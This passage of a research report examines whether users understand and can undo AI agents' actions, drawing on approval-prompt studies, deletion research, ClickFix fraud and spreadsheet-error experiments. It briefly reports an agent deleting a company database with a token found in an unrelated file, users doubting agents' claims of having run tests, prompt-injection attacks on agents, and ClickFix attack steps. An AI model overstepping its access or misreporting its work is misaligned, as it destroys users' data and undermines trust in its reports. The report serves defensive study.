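| Sandboxed trial | Yes, for files | Only if a change looks out of place | Files stay safe during the trial, but sent data doesn't come back |
| List of requirements and assumptions | Partly, for steps already taken | Yes, but it may repeat the agent's errors | No |
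| Intermediate checks | No | Yes, before later steps build on a mistake | No, but there is less work to repeat |

If the command that deletes the holiday videos first ran in a sandbox that covers full paths, the user would see a list of every file in the folder. If the list included dates, she might notice last month's clips and remember that she hasn't copied them. The combined-effect prompt would show her instruction to delete the old videos beside the plan to delete the whole folder, which might also remind her. If she noticed nothing and still expected to find the videos in the Trash, only the sandbox would protect her, and only until she accepted the changes.

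## What users say they understand, and what they think can be undone

If asked, the owner of the holiday videos would probably have said she understood the command. She knew which folder would disappear, and she felt sure she could get it back. Surveys of people who use agents collect answers like hers but usually don't test whether the answers are right.

### What practitioners say about their agents

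*Let the Agent Do It?*, by Salerno and colleagues, combines interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. About 90% of the survey respondents had worked in IT for at least three years.

In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood how their agents behaved, 24.3% said they partly did, and 0.9% said they didn't. The interviewees were less confident, and almost half described partial or no understanding. One said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me".

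Of the 115 survey respondents, 72 (62.6%) had doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed. Since 84 claimed full understanding, at least 41 must have said both. The two answers are compatible, because a developer can know how an agent calls its tools and still distrust its claim that it has run all the tests.

Practitioners get much of their understanding by checking work the agent has already done. In the survey, 73.9% said they review the agent's changes themselves, 67.0% look at its logs or displayed reasoning, and 39.1% check with another tool or agent. Users who respond to an approval prompt have to judge the action before any of this evidence about it exists.

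Only 107 people answered the questions about permission requests, because the other eight hadn't noticed agents asking for permission. Of the 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Many look at one part of the request, such as the file it names (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%). A third said they had become less careful over time.

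### What such answers can and cannot establish

A survey is a good way to find out what people want from a prompt and which actions worry them, but it can't show whether they would correctly predict what a command will do. It isn't very reliable even for how they behave. In the same survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, so at least 24 people said this without also saying that they read requests carefully. Some of them may count glancing at the file name as close attention.

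People also can't report mistakes they never discovered. One interviewee approved an action expecting one thing, and the agent did another. The interviewee could describe this only because they learned of the difference. Someone who approves a harmful command and never notices the damage would tell an interviewer that their approvals had gone well.

*Task-State Governance* (2026) compares what people felt with what they got right. It tested TaskVM, a system meant to make an agent's work in graphical interfaces easier to check and reverse, against an ordinary conversational agent:

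| | Conversational agent | TaskVM |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 70.8% | 70.4% |
| Completely correct | 45.0% | 57.1% |
| Felt control over recovery (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 5.56 |

Participants were right more often with TaskVM, but they were no more confident. A researcher who had asked only about confidence would have missed the improvement. The ratings of control have the same weakness, because people can feel able to reverse a mistake when they can't.

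Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers through professional contacts, Reddit and social media, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about agents. We therefore can't use the survey to estimate what share of all developers read their prompts. We also can't use the 47.7% figure to estimate how many dangerous commands developers would stop, since Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6% of them.

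### Four conditions for undoing an action

In practice, a user can completely undo an action only if:

1. An inverse operation exists, i.e. a way to bring back the earlier state.
2. She knows about it and is able to use it.
3. The time limit for using it hasn't passed.
4. Nobody outside has seen the result or acted on it.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets out similar requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. A full record of that state must exist, the user must already be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A log entry such as "deleted 12 customers" doesn't meet the first requirement, because it doesn't contain the customers' data.

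The table applies the four conditions to five common actions.

| Action | Inverse operation | Does the user know it? | Time limit | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a file to the Trash | Move it back | Usually | Until someone, or the system, empties the Trash | Usually none |
| Deleting a folder with `rm -r` | None built in; a backup or recovery software may help | She may look in the Trash | Until the drive clears the space, if she has no backup | Usually none |
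| Discarding uncommitted code | Usually none in Git | She may think Git has a copy | Depends on what else saved the code | Usually none |
| Sending an e-mail | Cancel it, if the service delays sending | Varies | Often a few seconds | The recipient |
| Disclosing a password | None, but she can change the password | Usually | Before someone uses it | Whoever received it |

Discarding uncommitted code can surprise even experienced developers. Git keeps the versions a developer has committed, so she can recover a file she committed last week. But if she has edited the file all morning without committing or staging it, `git restore .` replaces her edits with the version Git last recorded. Git can't recover those edits because it never had a copy of them. Her code editor may have kept one, depending on the editor and its settings.

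Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who was cautious about deletion after an agent had asked to delete the whole C: drive, and who relied on backups and Git to make mistakes recoverable. This is sensible, but these tools can restore only what Git had recorded or what existed when a backup ran.

An "undo" button for e-mail normally works because the service hasn't sent the message yet. Once the message has arrived, the sender can apologize or send a correction, but can't undo the delivery. Similarly, changing a disclosed password stops someone from logging in with it again, but doesn't take back anything they have already copied.

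The time limit on canceling a sent message is a particular problem for people who check an agent's work at the end, as 52.3% of the surveyed practitioners said they do. If an agent sends a message in the second minute of a one-hour task, the user may not learn of it until long after the limit has passed. She could still restore a deleted file from the Trash at that point.

### When undoing causes more damage

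Undoing a mistake can also destroy work that someone did after it. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a text file, and a second, legitimate edit followed. Restoring the saved copy of the file erased the second edit in all eight cases. A method that merged the versions kept the later edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both edits had changed the same line, it stopped without changing the file.

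They found a similar problem with a common Git command that undoes a commit by moving the project back one commit. If a colleague has committed something since the agent did, the command removes the colleague's commit from the project's current history instead of the agent's, though the colleague's file stays on the disk.

These tests show that a user needs to know what has happened since the action, as well as which command reverses it. They were small, used artificial files, and were chosen to probe particular claims, so they don't measure how often recovery goes wrong.

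### Why reading can be the least reversible action

Practitioners regard reading as the safest action an agent can take. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% said they were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, and 69.2% said they were less willing to let an agent delete files. On a separate question, 23.4% said they would never allow deletion.

This ranking makes sense if the danger is losing files. `cat ~/.aws/credentials` changes no files, but if the agent's model runs on another company's servers, the software sends the keys in that file to those servers as part of the command's output. The agent may later put the keys in a web request, a public code project or a message. Once someone has read a secret, the user can't reverse that the way she can restore a deleted file from a copy.

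Copies therefore make it easier to recover from a mistaken deletion but harder to undo a mistaken upload. If the holiday videos exist on three drives, the user can delete one copy and still have the others. If an agent has uploaded a private video and three strangers have saved it, deleting the upload doesn't remove their copies.

The harm also depends on what the agent read. A user can limit the damage by quickly replacing a password or an access key, but she has no way to replace her medical history or the contents of a private letter.

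Many practitioners distinguish between the kinds of data an agent might read. In the survey, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 58.9% said the same of e-mail or other personal information. But it is hard to recognize a sensitive file from its name. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had found the token it needed in a file unrelated to its task.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes between an agent's context (the text its model is working from) and the changes the agent has made in the outside world. The software can always return the context to an earlier point by cutting off everything after it, but changes to the outside world can be reversed only in part. For example, cutting the text can remove a password from the context, but it doesn't delete the password from a server's logs or from a message the agent has already sent.

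Waghmare and Sufi built a rule for this problem. Once an agent has read data, the rule treats any later action that could send data out as irreversible unless the user has approved every destination in advance. They applied it to recordings of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that included 29 attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. The rule would have paused all 29 harmful actions, while a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes would have paused 18.

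All 11 additional cases depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, which is plausible because a web address can carry data to the site's owner. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the simpler rule produced 1,895 prompts, and this rule added only nine more. The recordings can't show whether a user would have denied the 29 harmful actions.

### What people believe deletion does

Researchers studying deletion have mostly asked whether people know that "deleted" data may still exist. The video owner had nearly the opposite problem, since she believed that deleted files still existed when they might not.

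In *If I press delete, it's gone* (2018), Murillo, Kramm and colleagues interviewed 22 people in Germany who regularly deleted things online. Participants drew what they thought happened when they deleted an e-mail or a social media post. Four described only what they could see on the screen, such as a button and a trash can. The other 18 knew that something also happened on servers, though many used "server" and "cloud" interchangeably.

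The researchers also asked seven deletion experts what ordinary users ought to know. Many interviewees mentioned some of these facts without help, but few mentioned the ones that matter most for undoing a mistake:

- 16 of 22 said that it takes time before the data is really gone.
- 7 mentioned backups.
- 7 mentioned that other people might have a copy.

Participants who talked about backups mostly saw them as something a company keeps for its own purposes. Only two people in the discussion of e-mail, and one in the discussion of social media, thought backups were meant to help users recover data. Participants were often right to doubt that they could use these backups. For example, Railway's separate disaster backups helped PocketOS only because Railway stepped in.

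These numbers show what participants thought to mention in an interview. Someone who didn't mention backups may still know about them, and the questions were more about privacy than recovering files. The interviews also can't show whether a participant would have predicted the outcome of a particular deletion.

Other studies found similar gaps. In *I feel stupid I can't delete* (2017), Ramokapane, Rashid and Such interviewed people about deleting files from cloud storage. They attribute failed deletions to missing information, incomplete ideas of how the cloud works and poor interfaces. Some users coped by deleting files from only certain devices, which didn't always do what they wanted. *ExD* (2023), which reviews this research, cites a finding that cloud users are unsure how many copies of their data exist.

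Users who don't know how many copies of a file exist can delete more than they intended, or less. A user who assumes that her laptop and the cloud hold separate copies may delete the laptop's folder to save space, and the syncing software then deletes the cloud's copy too. A user who assumes there is only one copy of an embarrassing photo may delete it without realizing that it is still on her tablet.

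People may also avoid deletion for reasons unrelated to technical knowledge. *Deletion Considered Harmful* (2025) cites research that describes deletion as an irreversible decision made under uncertainty, since people have to guess what they will need later. A practitioner who rejects a deletion an agent proposes may know exactly what the command does and still not want to guess whether they will need the data.

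### A test with deleted messages

No published experiment seems to have asked people whether they could undo an agent's proposed action and then checked their answers. The closest study compared what people expected with what happened when they deleted a chat message. In *User Perception and Expectations on Deleting Instant Messages*, Schnitzler, Utz and colleagues (2018) recruited 125 people in a university cafeteria. Each sent a message from one phone, saw it arrive on a second phone, and deleted it from the first. Before seeing the second phone again, participants answered questions about what they expected.

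At the time, the three apps in the study handled deletion differently:

| App | What "delete" did | Result matched expectations |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | Let the sender choose between "for me" and "for everyone" | 31 of 39 (80%) |
| Facebook Messenger | Removed the message only from the sender's phone | 32 of 45 (71%) |
| Skype | Removed the message for everyone | 20 of 41 (49%) |

At least ten Facebook Messenger users expected deleting the message to remove it from the recipient's phone, but it stayed there. Someone who made that mistake with a message sent in anger would think she had withdrawn it. Skype users could make the opposite mistake, deleting the message from the other person's phone when they expected to delete it only from their own.

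The percentages come from a question that participants answered after seeing the result, so some may have remembered their expectations as more accurate than they were. Others may have predicted the deletion correctly but reported a mismatch because the app left a note saying that someone had deleted a message. Five WhatsApp users and three Skype users gave such a note as their reason. The participants were also young and considered themselves good with phones.

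The difference between WhatsApp and Skype was statistically significant. Schnitzler and colleagues attribute this to WhatsApp's explicit choice, though the apps differed in other ways. If they are right, an approval prompt could help by showing where an action takes effect, for example "removes this file from your laptop and from the four people you share it with".

The study also shows how quickly knowledge about undoing goes out of date. WhatsApp first gave users seven minutes to delete a message for everyone, then announced a limit of 68 minutes and 16 seconds. WeChat allowed two minutes and Line allowed 24 hours, while Skype didn't state its limit. A user who knows one app's rule could easily assume it applies to another.

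WhatsApp could delete a message after the recipient had read it, but the recipient might still remember what they had read. The participants saw only whether the text was still on the second phone, which tests the first three conditions better than the fourth.

### Students who wanted to approve an e-mail

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science students to do five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer. The agent found a payment deadline, wrote and sent an e-mail to a professor, compared internships, planned a schedule and checked which version of an assignment to submit. The students rated each task on several scales from 1 to 5.

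Students wanted the agent to ask first more for the e-mail task than for any other, with an average rating of 4.65 compared with 2.40 to 2.85 for the rest. Their trust averaged 3.10 for the e-mail and at least 3.80 for the other tasks. All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the e-mail without asking. One had told it to send the message but still wanted a chance to review the text first.

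Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning that users accept the quality of the agent's work but regret that it acted without their approval. They suggest that students reacted to an action that was irreversible and visible to someone else, not simply to high stakes. They cite the assignment check, which drew no such reaction even though they classed it as both high-stakes and irreversible.

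That comparison is weaker than it looks. The agent only recommended which file to submit, and the student could still reject the recommendation, so nothing irreversible had happened. The e-mail also got the lowest success rating (3.70, compared with at least 4.30 for the other tasks), so some of the distrust may have been about its quality. The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks differ in several ways and that their study can't separate the causes.

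Eight students were also surprised that the agent had saved the schedule as a file, which they could have deleted in a second. Evidently, being able to undo an action doesn't make people happy to find out about it afterward. Because the researchers decided which tasks were reversible, the study shows when students wanted to be asked, but not whether they could tell which actions they could undo.

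### Putting reversibility into the prompt

If users can't reliably judge whether an action can be undone, software could do it for them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by reversibility and impact to decide which ones need a person's approval. Yan cites a similar classification for actions that agents take on mobile phones. Both approaches depend on classifying the actions correctly.

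Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help label 536 tools on a five-step scale from "no effect" to "irreversible". Sufi then reviewed 148 of them. His ratings matched the existing labels for 75 tools, and he rated 67 as harder to undo and six as easier. An AI had suggested most of his ratings, so this wasn't an independent check. Some disagreements were about what to count, such as whether an outsider might notice the change or who would have to carry out the recovery.

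It may also be impossible to label an action simply as reversible or irreversible. Whether closing a browser tab can be undone, for example, depends on the page and the browser. When Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened a tab containing unsaved text, the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox restored text typed into a simple form, but Safari did not. All three lost text typed into a more elaborate editor.

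Salerno and colleagues propose that a prompt should say whether the user can reverse an action and how. For the holiday videos, the software could tell from the command that they won't be recoverable from the Trash, but it would need access to the backup drive to find out which clips aren't copied there.

The approvals of the timesheet deletion in Yan's experiment suggest that warning users an action is permanent may not be enough. A prompt that names the recovery method and its deadline would give users something more specific to check, but nobody appears to have tested whether it changes their decisions.

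## What ClickFix fraud shows about running commands one does not understand

ClickFix is a fraud in which a web page persuades visitors to run a harmful command on their own computers. Victims risk their own passwords, money and files, whereas participants in the approval experiments lost nothing if they made a mistake. The fraud shows that some people run commands they would have refused if they had understood them. Working out how many people do this and what they misunderstand is much harder.

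### How the fraud works

MITRE's *User Execution* (2025), an entry in a catalog of attack techniques, calls the method "malicious copy and paste". A typical case goes like this:

1. A visitor reaches the page through an e-mail, an advertisement, a search result or an ordinary website that criminals have broken into.
2. The page shows a false error message or imitates the checks that websites use to keep out bots.
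3. Code on the page puts a command on the visitor's clipboard.
4. The page tells her to open a program that accepts commands, paste, and press Enter.
5. The command downloads malware. This is often an infostealer, which collects saved passwords and the browser cookies that keep people logged in.

According to Help Net Security's *ClickFix is changing the economics of social engineering* (2026), a ClickFix page fills the clipboard before the visitor sees any instructions. She hasn't copied any text herself, so she may not realize she is about to paste a command.

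Sometimes the problem on the screen is real. In a variant called CrashFix, which researchers identified in January 2026, the attackers crash the visitor's browser and then offer to restore it.

Fraudsters were already persuading people to paste code before ClickFix appeared in late 2023. In an older fraud called self-XSS, the victim pastes code into her web browser, usually because someone has promised her a reward or a way to hack a website. The code instead gives the fraudster control of her account. She may know that she is running code and be wrong only about what it does. SC Media's *Cisco Talos warns of ClickFix attacks using trusted services* describes a campaign of this kind, active since October 2025, in which cryptocurrency traders receive fake security reports and instructions to paste code into Chrome. The code can change the address they send their money to.

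### What the published figures count

The most direct figure comes from Microsoft, which in early 2025 saw thousands of devices a month on which a user had run a ClickFix command. These devices had security software that monitors for intrusions. The figure counts devices rather than people, and includes only those Microsoft could observe.

A much better-known Microsoft figure is 47%. *17,000 URLs Reveal How ClickFix Turns Trusted Websites Into Malware Traps* (The Hacker News, 2026) says that ClickFix accounted for that share of the initial-access cases (cases of attackers getting into a system) that Microsoft's Defender Experts handled in 2025. *Threat Actors Don't Want Better Attacks. They Want Repeatable Ones* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes it as a share of the attacks in Microsoft's notifications. Both describe a share of the attacks Microsoft identified, so the figure doesn't measure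 how many people who saw a ClickFix page ran the command.

Microsoft's incident responders report quite different percentages. Attackers got in through phishing in 23% of the intrusions they investigated between July 2025 and June 2026, up from 7% a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* adds that the share for social engineering (manipulating people into helping an attacker) fell from 15% to 7%.

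These percentages don't contradict the 47%, because the two teams see different cases. A ClickFix attack that security software stops early may lead to a notification but never need an investigation. The responders also don't publish a separate category for ClickFix, so a case that began with an e-mail linking to a ClickFix page could count as phishing. The categories may not be stable either. For the year to June 2025, Microsoft (2025) originally gave 6% for phishing and 10% for social engineering, but the newer comparison gives 7% and 15%.

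InfoCom's *Η AI επιταχύνει τις κυβερνοεπιθέσεις και αυξάνει την πίεση στις επιχειρήσεις* (2026) says that user execution, valid accounts, social engineering and phishing together made up 73.3% of attempts to get into systems. This figure doesn't measure how often attackers try to persuade people to run commands, because it includes logins with stolen passwords, which don't require the victim to run anything.

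Infections with particular malware are also a poor measure. Microsoft's figures for the 20 worst-affected countries add up to about 268,000 Windows devices affected by Lumma Stealer, the infostealer that ClickFix pages most often deliver, between mid-March and mid-May 2025. But criminals also spread Lumma through pirated software and other downloads, and Microsoft doesn't say how many of these infections began with a pasted command.

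Counts published by companies that sell security products indicate that ClickFix fraud is common, but they don't measure what share of visitors fall for it. CTM360 found 17,000 web addresses connected with ClickFix, but that doesn't show how many people visited them. Netskope Threat Labs' *ClickFix* ranks it as the most prevalent threat in the company's data, but also reports a 31% fall from the previous period. ClickFix was the leading way of delivering malware in the attacks ReliaQuest studied between March and May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ClickFix Now Cybercriminals' Favorite Malware Delivery Technique*.

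### Why nobody can calculate a comprehension rate from them

To calculate how often people fall for ClickFix, researchers would need to know how many people saw the instructions. Suppose 3,000 people ran a ClickFix command in a month. That would be 5% of viewers if 60,000 people had seen the instructions, but only 0.1% if 3 million had.

Microsoft reports that one advertising campaign in April 2025 could send tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands, to scam pages in a single day. But only some of those pages used ClickFix, and the thousands of affected devices came from many campaigns, so dividing devices by visitors would not show what share of people who saw a ClickFix page ran the command.

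Criminals can rent a complete ClickFix kit for $250 a month or buy one for $1,800, according to the security company ReversingLabs. At those prices, and with enough visitors, they could make money even if almost everyone closed the page, so the fraud's success as a business doesn't show how often users are fooled.

Studies of ordinary phishing provide better data. In *Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018), researchers sent fake phishing e-mails to 1,350 students, and 741 (55%) clicked the link. The rate ranged from 42% to 78% depending on the e-mail, so even a good measurement of one ClickFix page might not apply to another.

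People also drop out between steps. In *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company* (2023), 26% of the employees clicked the link in a test e-mail, but only 17% went on to enter their data. A ClickFix victim has to do more than either group, because she must open another program and paste a command into it. She is probably less likely to finish than to click a link, but these studies can't show how much less likely.

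Some companies test their employees with imitation ClickFix pages. Beauceron Security's *Beauceron Launches Industry-First ClickFix Phishing Simulations* describes a product that records whether employees click the link and then press the copy button. This would show how many employees get close to running the command, but some who press "copy" may still become suspicious when they have to paste the text into an unfamiliar window. A stricter test could use a harmless command that only reports that it has run, and then ask employees what they had expected it to do.

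That last question matters because not running the command doesn't show that a visitor understood it, just as denying an agent's prompt doesn't show that a user understood the prompt. A visitor may leave the page because she is using her phone or has lost interest in the website.

### What a victim may have misunderstood

Some victims probably never look at the command, because it is already on the clipboard and takes only two key presses to paste and run.

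Others may look at the command and not understand it. MITRE notes that attackers may encode commands to hide their purpose, and Microsoft has found commands that attackers had split into fragments or filled with meaningless characters. Many commands also contain a phrase that appears to confirm the user isn't a robot. A victim who reads only that phrase may conclude that the command does what the page promised.

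An experienced programmer might not be able to decode such a command at a glance either, but she would still refuse to run it because she knows that a website doesn't need her to run a command to check that she is human. This knowledge protects her better than being able to read commands, and people without software training can learn it too.

A third possibility is that victims don't know they are running a program. ClickFix pages often send Windows users to the Run box, a small window that starts programs by name and also accepts whole commands. Microsoft thinks the attackers rely on most people not knowing what this box is for. To someone who has never seen it, pasting text there may seem no different from typing a code into a web form.

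The evidence for Microsoft's view is indirect. Early ClickFix pages sent people to Windows Terminal or PowerShell, programs made for entering commands, and attackers later switched to the Run box. But Arsen's *ClickFix Attacks* reports that in March 2026 Microsoft found a campaign using Terminal again, which avoided security software that watched the Run box. Attackers therefore also choose programs to avoid detection, so their choice is weak evidence of what users know.

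### How similar this is to approving an agent's command

| | ClickFix | Agent approval |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the command | A criminal, through a web page | An agent the user has chosen to use |
| The reason given | An error to fix or a check to pass | A step in the user's task |
| Why she might trust it | A familiar logo or website | The agent's earlier work and its developer's reputation |
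| What she has to do | Open a program, paste and press Enter | Click "Allow" |
| How many such commands are harmful | Nearly all | Probably few |

In both ClickFix fraud and work with an AI agent, the user believes she must let a command run to get something she wants, such as a web page or a finished task. She also gets a reason for running it, which is much easier to judge than the command. If "this will fix the error" sounds plausible, she may treat it as information about what the command does.

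ClickFix victims have to make more effort than people who approve an agent's command. One campaign against Mac users kept asking each victim for the computer's password until they typed it correctly. This suggests adding steps to an approval prompt wouldn't stop everyone. It could still stop many people, because victim counts leave out anyone who gave up halfway.

The closest parallel is a case described in The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac*. A sponsored Google result led the writer to instructions on ChatGPT's genuine web address. They explained how to open Terminal, gave a command to copy, and described what it supposedly did. When he ran the command on an isolated virtual computer, it installed malware. A user could have read the whole page carefully and still been wrong about what the command would do, because the explanation was false.

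The author argues that search engines and AI assistants have taught Mac users to paste commands they can't understand. Both mainly give answers as text, so they tend to offer a command where older guides showed menus and screenshots. This is plausible, and he has written such guides for a long time, but he gives no data on how people's habits have changed. Approving dozens of harmless commands from an agent might encourage the same habit.

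The comparison fails in an important way. Adaptive Security's *The Verification Step That Isn't One* recommends teaching people that no genuine verification step involves running a command, and this simple rule is enough to protect visitors to a ClickFix page. It doesn't help an agent's user, who often wants the agent to run commands. She has to distinguish a few harmful commands from many useful ones, which is harder than refusing them all.

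However, ClickFix pages are designed to deceive users, whereas most agents that propose a harmful command have made a mistake, and their description of the command may be accurate enough to reveal the problem. ClickFix is therefore a better model for cases in which an attacker has planted instructions for the agent to follow. Criminals have already adapted the fraud. Help Net Security mentions PromptFix, which targets AI tools, and ConsentFix, which abuses the screens where people give an app access to their accounts.

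### Warnings about pasted commands

Windows Terminal can warn users before they paste several lines of text. Microsoft says these warnings might have deterred potential victims and led the attackers to change their tactics.

Apple added a similar defense to macOS 26.4 in March 2026. The system now checks commands that users paste into Terminal and warns them if a command might be malicious. Attackers soon began sending people to Script Editor, another Mac program that can run commands. Adaptive Security says some pages now ask visitors to type a few characters instead of pasting, which avoids defenses that monitor the clipboard.

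In October 2026, Google added a check to Chrome that can send the clipboard's contents, with personal data removed, to Google's Safe Browsing service and warn the user if the service recognizes a ClickFix command. The check happens in the browser, so it doesn't depend on which program the attacker wants the victim to open.

The attackers' changes suggest the warnings worked to some extent, since criminals have little reason to abandon a method that still brings in enough victims. But neither Microsoft's account nor the reports on Apple's defense include figures for how many people stopped after seeing a warning and how many ignored it. The 31% fall in Netskope's data could have many causes.

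The evidence for training is also indirect. Adaptive Security, which has a commercial interest in the subject, cites a 28-day experiment at Carnegie Mellon University with 515 people. Those who received a short lesson immediately after clicking a link in a fake phishing e-mail were far less likely to click a similar link later. The experiment measured clicks. People who have learned to distrust links may still trust a page they reached through an ordinary search.

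Other defenses don't require the user to recognize anything. Companies can disable the Run box for employees who don't need it. Microsoft also collects suspicious commands from the Run box's history, extracts the web addresses they contact, and blocks those addresses on other customers' devices. Users of those devices can still paste the command and press Enter, but the command can't download the malware.

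## What spreadsheets and end-user programming show about non-technical review

People with no training in software have written spreadsheet formulas for more than forty years, and many now write rules for their lights and heating. Researchers call this end-user programming because people write the programs for their own use. They have to predict what an instruction will make a computer do, as does someone who approves an agent's command. No one seems to have tested untrained people on shell commands, so research on end-user programming is the closest available evidence.

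### How small error rates add up

A shop owner might keep her monthly sales in cells B2 to B13 and add them up with `=SUM(B2:B12)`, which leaves out December. The total still looks plausible, but it is wrong, and so is every figure calculated from it, such as her tax.

Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii has studied such errors since the 1990s. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, averages 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone. They got 3.9% of the cells wrong. If each cell has a chance *e* of being wrong, a result depends on *N* cells, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is:

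1 − (1 − *e*)^*N*

For 25 cells at 3.9%, that is 1 − 0.961²⁵, or 63%.

| Share of cells that are wrong | Chance of an error in 25 cells | Chance of an error in 100 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 20% | 60% |
| 1.7% | 35% | 82% |
| 3.9% | 63% | 98% |

In *Hitting the Wall*, Panko had 72 business students build spreadsheets to work out a bid for building a wall, a task that takes about 25 cells. They got 1.7% of the cells wrong, and 38% of the spreadsheets contained at least one error.

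The error rate in working spreadsheets is less certain. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2009), in *Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, point out that the usual estimate of 5% of formulas rests on five studies and only 43 spreadsheets. In earlier work, they found errors in about 0.9% of cells, not counting fixed numbers typed into formulas. Even at that rate, a result that depends on 100 cells is more likely than not to contain an error. Panko lists 85 spreadsheets that professional auditors and others inspected, usually spending days on each, and they found errors in 94% of them. Companies may have sent their most complicated spreadsheets to be audited, so the figure may be lower for spreadsheets in general.

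The same arithmetic applies to a series of approvals. If a user has a 1% chance of approving something harmful at each prompt (a made-up figure), her chance of doing so at least once in 50 prompts is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%.

### Looking for planted errors

Approving an action is more like checking a formula than writing one. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), Panko gave 60 students a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. Working alone, the students found 63% of the errors. They then checked the spreadsheet again in groups of three and found 83%.

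The groups found no new errors in their meetings. They only combined what the members had already found, and one group dropped an error that a member had spotted. If three people each miss 37% of the errors independently, only 5% (0.37³) should escape all three. The groups missed 17%, so their members must often have missed the same errors. A colleague who looks over an agent's command may therefore add less protection than one might expect, especially if she knows the same things as the user.

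Across nine such experiments with over 1,000 participants, people found 60% of the errors on average, but the rate varied greatly by type of error. Panko describes an experiment in which experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than 10% found each of the three hardest, and nobody found all 14.

In another experiment, business students with more than 250 hours of spreadsheet experience were faster than students with little or none, but they didn't find more errors. But in the UNIX experiments, only the experts could write the connected commands. Experience may have mattered less with spreadsheets because even a beginner can read `=SUM(B2:B12)`. To notice that it leaves out a month, she has to remember that the year has twelve, and practice with spreadsheets doesn't help with that.

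Omissions are particularly hard to notice. Panko warns that reviewers rarely detect them, and in one of his experiments they accounted for 31% of the errors people made while building a spreadsheet. A user who reads an agent's request to delete a calendar event has a similar problem, because the request leaves out the e-mails that the deletion will send to guests.

*A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* cautions against applying laboratory error rates to working spreadsheets, and notes that most participants in the laboratory studies had no training in finding errors. They therefore represent people who use agents better than they represent auditors. But they had an advantage over most users because they knew they were looking for errors, and many were also studying information systems.

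### Confidence before and after checking

Panko (2008), in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, asked 80 students to build a company's income statement and estimate the chance that they had made a mistake. Those who worked alone estimated an 18% chance on average, but 86% of them had made a mistake. Groups of three estimated 13%, and 27% of the groups had made one. Panko later showed one class these results and asked those who had worked alone whether they thought they were among the few who had made no mistakes. Well over half raised their hands.

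In a second experiment, 55 students built two spreadsheets each. Panko told about half of them beforehand that 80% of earlier students had made errors on one task and 40% on the other. About seven of the 28 students he warned (25%) got both spreadsheets right, compared with about two of the other 27 (7%). The difference is statistically significant at the usual threshold only in a one-sided test. The warning may well have helped, but three quarters of the warned students still made an error in at least one spreadsheet.

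Doing the work also made students more confident. On average, they put the chance of an error at 49% before they started and 38% afterward. Panko attributes this to people catching some mistakes along the way and concluding that they are good at catching them. A user who stopped an agent's bad command could draw the same conclusion without knowing whether she had let other bad commands through.

Panko cites research showing that experts judge their own accuracy well only if they regularly get detailed feedback. Expert bridge players judge theirs well because they analyze each hand afterward. Blackjack dealers are no better than other people at judging their chances, since their job doesn't require them to study the outcomes. A user who approves commands all day is more like the dealer, because she may never find out if one of them sent a private file to a stranger.

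### Rules in plain words

A spreadsheet can contain thousands of formulas, but a home-automation rule is usually a single sentence, such as "If it is raining, close the windows". Services such as IFTTT ("if this, then that") let people create these rules without learning a programming language. An approval prompt that describes one action in plain words looks much like one of these rules.

In *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019), Brackenbury and colleagues tested whether people could predict what trigger-action rules would do. They identified ten kinds of bugs, related to timing, the order of events and users' mistaken expectations. They then showed 153 people finished rules, half of which contained a bug. For most kinds of bugs, participants had more trouble predicting what faulty rules would do than sound ones. Reviewers most need to predict what faulty instructions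 will do, so good results on sound rules would overstate how useful their review is.

*Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming* (Huang and Cakmak, 2015) gives examples of these mistakes. Of the 42 participants, 22 had never programmed and 17 had done "a little". They first created some rules, then answered questions about other rules. The correct answer to each question below is no.

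| Rule | Question | Answered no |
|---|---|---|
| If I arrive at home and the time is between 6 and 11 p.m., turn the lights on | You arrive at 5 p.m. Will the lights turn on? | 24 of 42 |
| If the time is 6 p.m., turn the lights on | Will the lights turn off by themselves? | 39 of 42 |
| If it is snowing, set the thermostat to 75°F | Will the thermostat turn off when the snow stops? | 27 of 42 |

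In the first case, 18 people expected the lights to come on at 6 p.m. or at some point during the evening. But the rule takes effect only at the moment of arrival, and 5 p.m. was too early to trigger it.

On the thermostat question, which is about reversibility, fifteen people thought the system would undo its own action once the reason for it had passed. Participants made the same mistake when they wrote rules. Huang and Cakmak asked for a thermostat that stayed off as much as possible and heated the house only in cold weather. Thirty-three participants wrote a rule that turned the heating on, but only six added one to turn it off again.

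These answers are wrong only under the researchers' definition of how the system works. The words "if it is snowing" would also fit a thermostat that switches itself off when the snow stops. Huang and Cakmak trace much of the confusion to interfaces that don't separate events, which happen at one moment, from states, which last. Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro (2025), in *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible*, describe the same confusion among non-programmers and test which wording helps.

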